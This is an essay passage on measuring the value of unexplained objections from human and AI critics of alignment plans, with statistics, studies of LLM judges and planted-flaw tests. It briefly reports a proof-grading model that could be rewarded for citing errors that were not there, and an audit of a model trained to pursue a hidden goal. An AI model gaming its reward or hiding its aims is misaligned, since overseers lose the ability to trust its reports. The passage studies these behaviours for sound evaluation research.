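Suppose E is 0.6, J is 0.8 and G is 0.9. The formula's accuracy is then 0.54. If C is zero, the critic's own accuracy is 0.43, and the team should prefer the formula. If C is 0.3, her accuracy is 0.58, and the formula leaves out something valuable in her judgment. With these values of E, J and G, she is more accurate than the formula whenever C is above about 0.23.

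C is therefore the relevant number when a critic senses something that isn't on the team's list. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, combined results from 249 judgment tasks and found that replacing people with formulas fitted to their own judgments improved accuracy on average. In most of these tasks, what people added beyond the listed cues did not make up for their inconsistency. But the researchers had chosen tasks whose cues could be listed, and an alignment critic may be alarmed by something missing from the list. Estimating C also requires known outcomes.

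### Learning judgment from journals' decisions

A language model can learn directly from text, so nobody has to list the features. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on thousands of short descriptions of published research ideas. Each description was labelled with one of four tiers, based on the standing of the journal that had accepted the work, and left out the methods, results and authors. The models then judged 120 new ideas in management research. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also judged these ideas, rating eight each.

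| Judge | Correct tier (chance is 25%) | Better of two ideas (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual editors | 36% | not reported |
| Majority of editors, excluding ties | 42% | not reported |
| General AI models | 31% on average | 74–79% |
| Models trained on journals' decisions | 55–59% | 84% |
| Model trained to reason in writing first | 40% | not reported |

The trained models learned a standard that editors apply collectively but could not apply reliably as individuals. Editors' career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. As in the AI-research experiments by Wen and by Mule, models trained on outcomes alone did better than models trained to write out their reasoning. Gong and colleagues report that their reasoning model did almost as well as the others when its written reasoning matched its verdict, but very badly when it didn't.

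The right-hand column weakens the paper's conclusion that general models have almost no such judgment. The same kind of model that was close to chance at naming the tier picked the better of two ideas more than three quarters of the time. Several models called nearly everything good, which badly lowers a score based on exact tiers but leaves the ranking intact. Training raised the score on pairs by only 8 percentage points, which suggests that much of what the models learned was probably where journals set the cutoffs between tiers.

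Some of the rest may come from topic, because journals have favourite subjects and a model could learn which subjects go with which tier. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done well if surface clues were enough, but a model may need training to pick out the clues that matter. When they cut the descriptions to a short statement, their largest model fell only from 55 to 49 per cent, while a small one fell from 58 to 33.

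General models also seem to do better when given a whole paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a model's overall score for finance papers predicted publication in a top-three journal, while the authors' school and publishing record did not. The model's judgments of correctness and exposition provided the useful information, and giving it a guide for referees didn't help.

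An alignment team could train a model on the field's past decisions in the same way, but the model would learn which proposals researchers approved rather than which ones work.

### AI critics that detect more than they state

AI models can also have unexplained objections. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of text. People who read the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. But the models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at explaining why in a criticism, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

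Those models were far weaker than today's, which routinely describe specific faults in code and proofs. Where somebody can check the fault, developers can also train a model to report it properly. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade mathematical proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark while citing errors that weren't there, so DeepSeek added a second check on whether the cited errors were real. The grader's marks stayed as accurate as before, and the quality of its analyses, as scored by that check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

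A human critic pressed for a reason may also give a false one, but DeepSeek could catch the false reasons because written mathematics either contains the claimed error or doesn't.

The gap appears to persist where no such check exists. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 was slightly worse at placing research ideas when it reasoned at length than when it answered immediately. This tested whether reasoning improves a verdict, whereas Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model can state what it has detected. Still, a team that uses AI to review a plan should record the model's verdict separately from its list of flaws. If the model rates a plan as likely to fail over many runs but names no convincing flaw, the team has a second unexplained objection, but this time it can measure the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate on thousands of cases with known answers.

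### Keeping score

A human critic's record takes much longer to build. She has to rate every proposal she reads, including the ones she likes, before she discusses it with anyone. The ratings should stay private where possible, so they can't change a proposal's outcome. Someone also has to write down in advance what will count as failure and when to check for it.

Suppose a critic does this for 40 proposals, and 25 of them fail. She had flagged 20 of the 25 that failed and 6 of the 15 that proved sound.

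| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Sound | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Her hit rate is 80 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 40 per cent, so her likelihood ratio is 2.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.8. At the lower end, her objections provide almost no evidence, and at the upper end, they are slightly more informative than those of the critic in the earlier worked example. If 30 per cent of proposals like the team's fail, her objection could raise the estimated chance of failure to anywhere from 31 to 62 per cent. Four times as many cases with the same rates would only narrow the interval to 1.4 to 2.8.

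Even this overstates what the team has learned, because most of her objections probably came with reasons. If only 8 of the 26 were unexplained, and 6 of those 8 concerned proposals that failed, the ratio for her unexplained objections is 1.8, with an interval from about 0.4 to 7.8. That interval is too wide for the team to tell whether her hunches are informative, even after 40 resolved cases.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the first interval comes from the 15 sound proposals. Adding 15 more failures with the same hit rate would hardly change the interval (1.1 to 3.8), while adding 15 more sound proposals would narrow it to between 1.2 and 3.2. Sound proposals are harder to collect in alignment because one bad result can show that a method fails, but no number of good results on current models shows that it will work on much more capable ones. The early entries in any record will therefore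 be mostly failures, and many long-range proposals may never be entered.

### Smaller tests and planted flaws

Since the outcomes that matter most are missing, teams have to score critics on something else, and the simplest substitute is a smaller version of the same question. If a critic doubts that truthfulness will carry over from easy questions to hard ones, she can predict what will happen when the team trains a current model on questions that schoolchildren can check and tests it on questions that only specialists can check. A few dozen such predictions would take months instead of decades, but a good score would show only that she understands how current models generalise.

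Planting flaws gives quicker results. The team takes a set of plans, has someone add a serious mistake to a random half of them, and asks the critic to rate them all without telling her which ones were changed. She doesn't have to find the mistake. This tests hunches directly, which the code-review experiments did not do.

Researchers already use planted flaws to test AI critics and people who audit AI models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Trained AI critics caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, though the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which did not, had no access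 to the model's internal workings or its training data.

Planting a flaw in a plan produces a known failure, the kind of case that narrows the interval least. The team has to treat the unaltered plans as sound, though they may have flaws of their own. If a critic correctly distrusts one of them, her objection will be recorded as a false alarm. The team can reduce this problem by using plans that have modest goals and that experiments have already confirmed, or by comparing ratings of the altered and unaltered versions of the same plan, shown either to different critics or to the same critic months apart.

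The test also changes how people read. As with the code reviewers told to focus on security, a critic who knows that half the plans contain a planted flaw will probably score better than she would in her normal reading. She may also learn to recognise the planter's style. Mixing a few altered plans into her normal reading would be fairer, provided she agrees to it beforehand and the team tells her before she spends long on one.

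The remaining limit, which has no such remedy, is that a person can plant only flaws that somebody already understands. An unexplained objection is most valuable when it points to a flaw that nobody has thought of.
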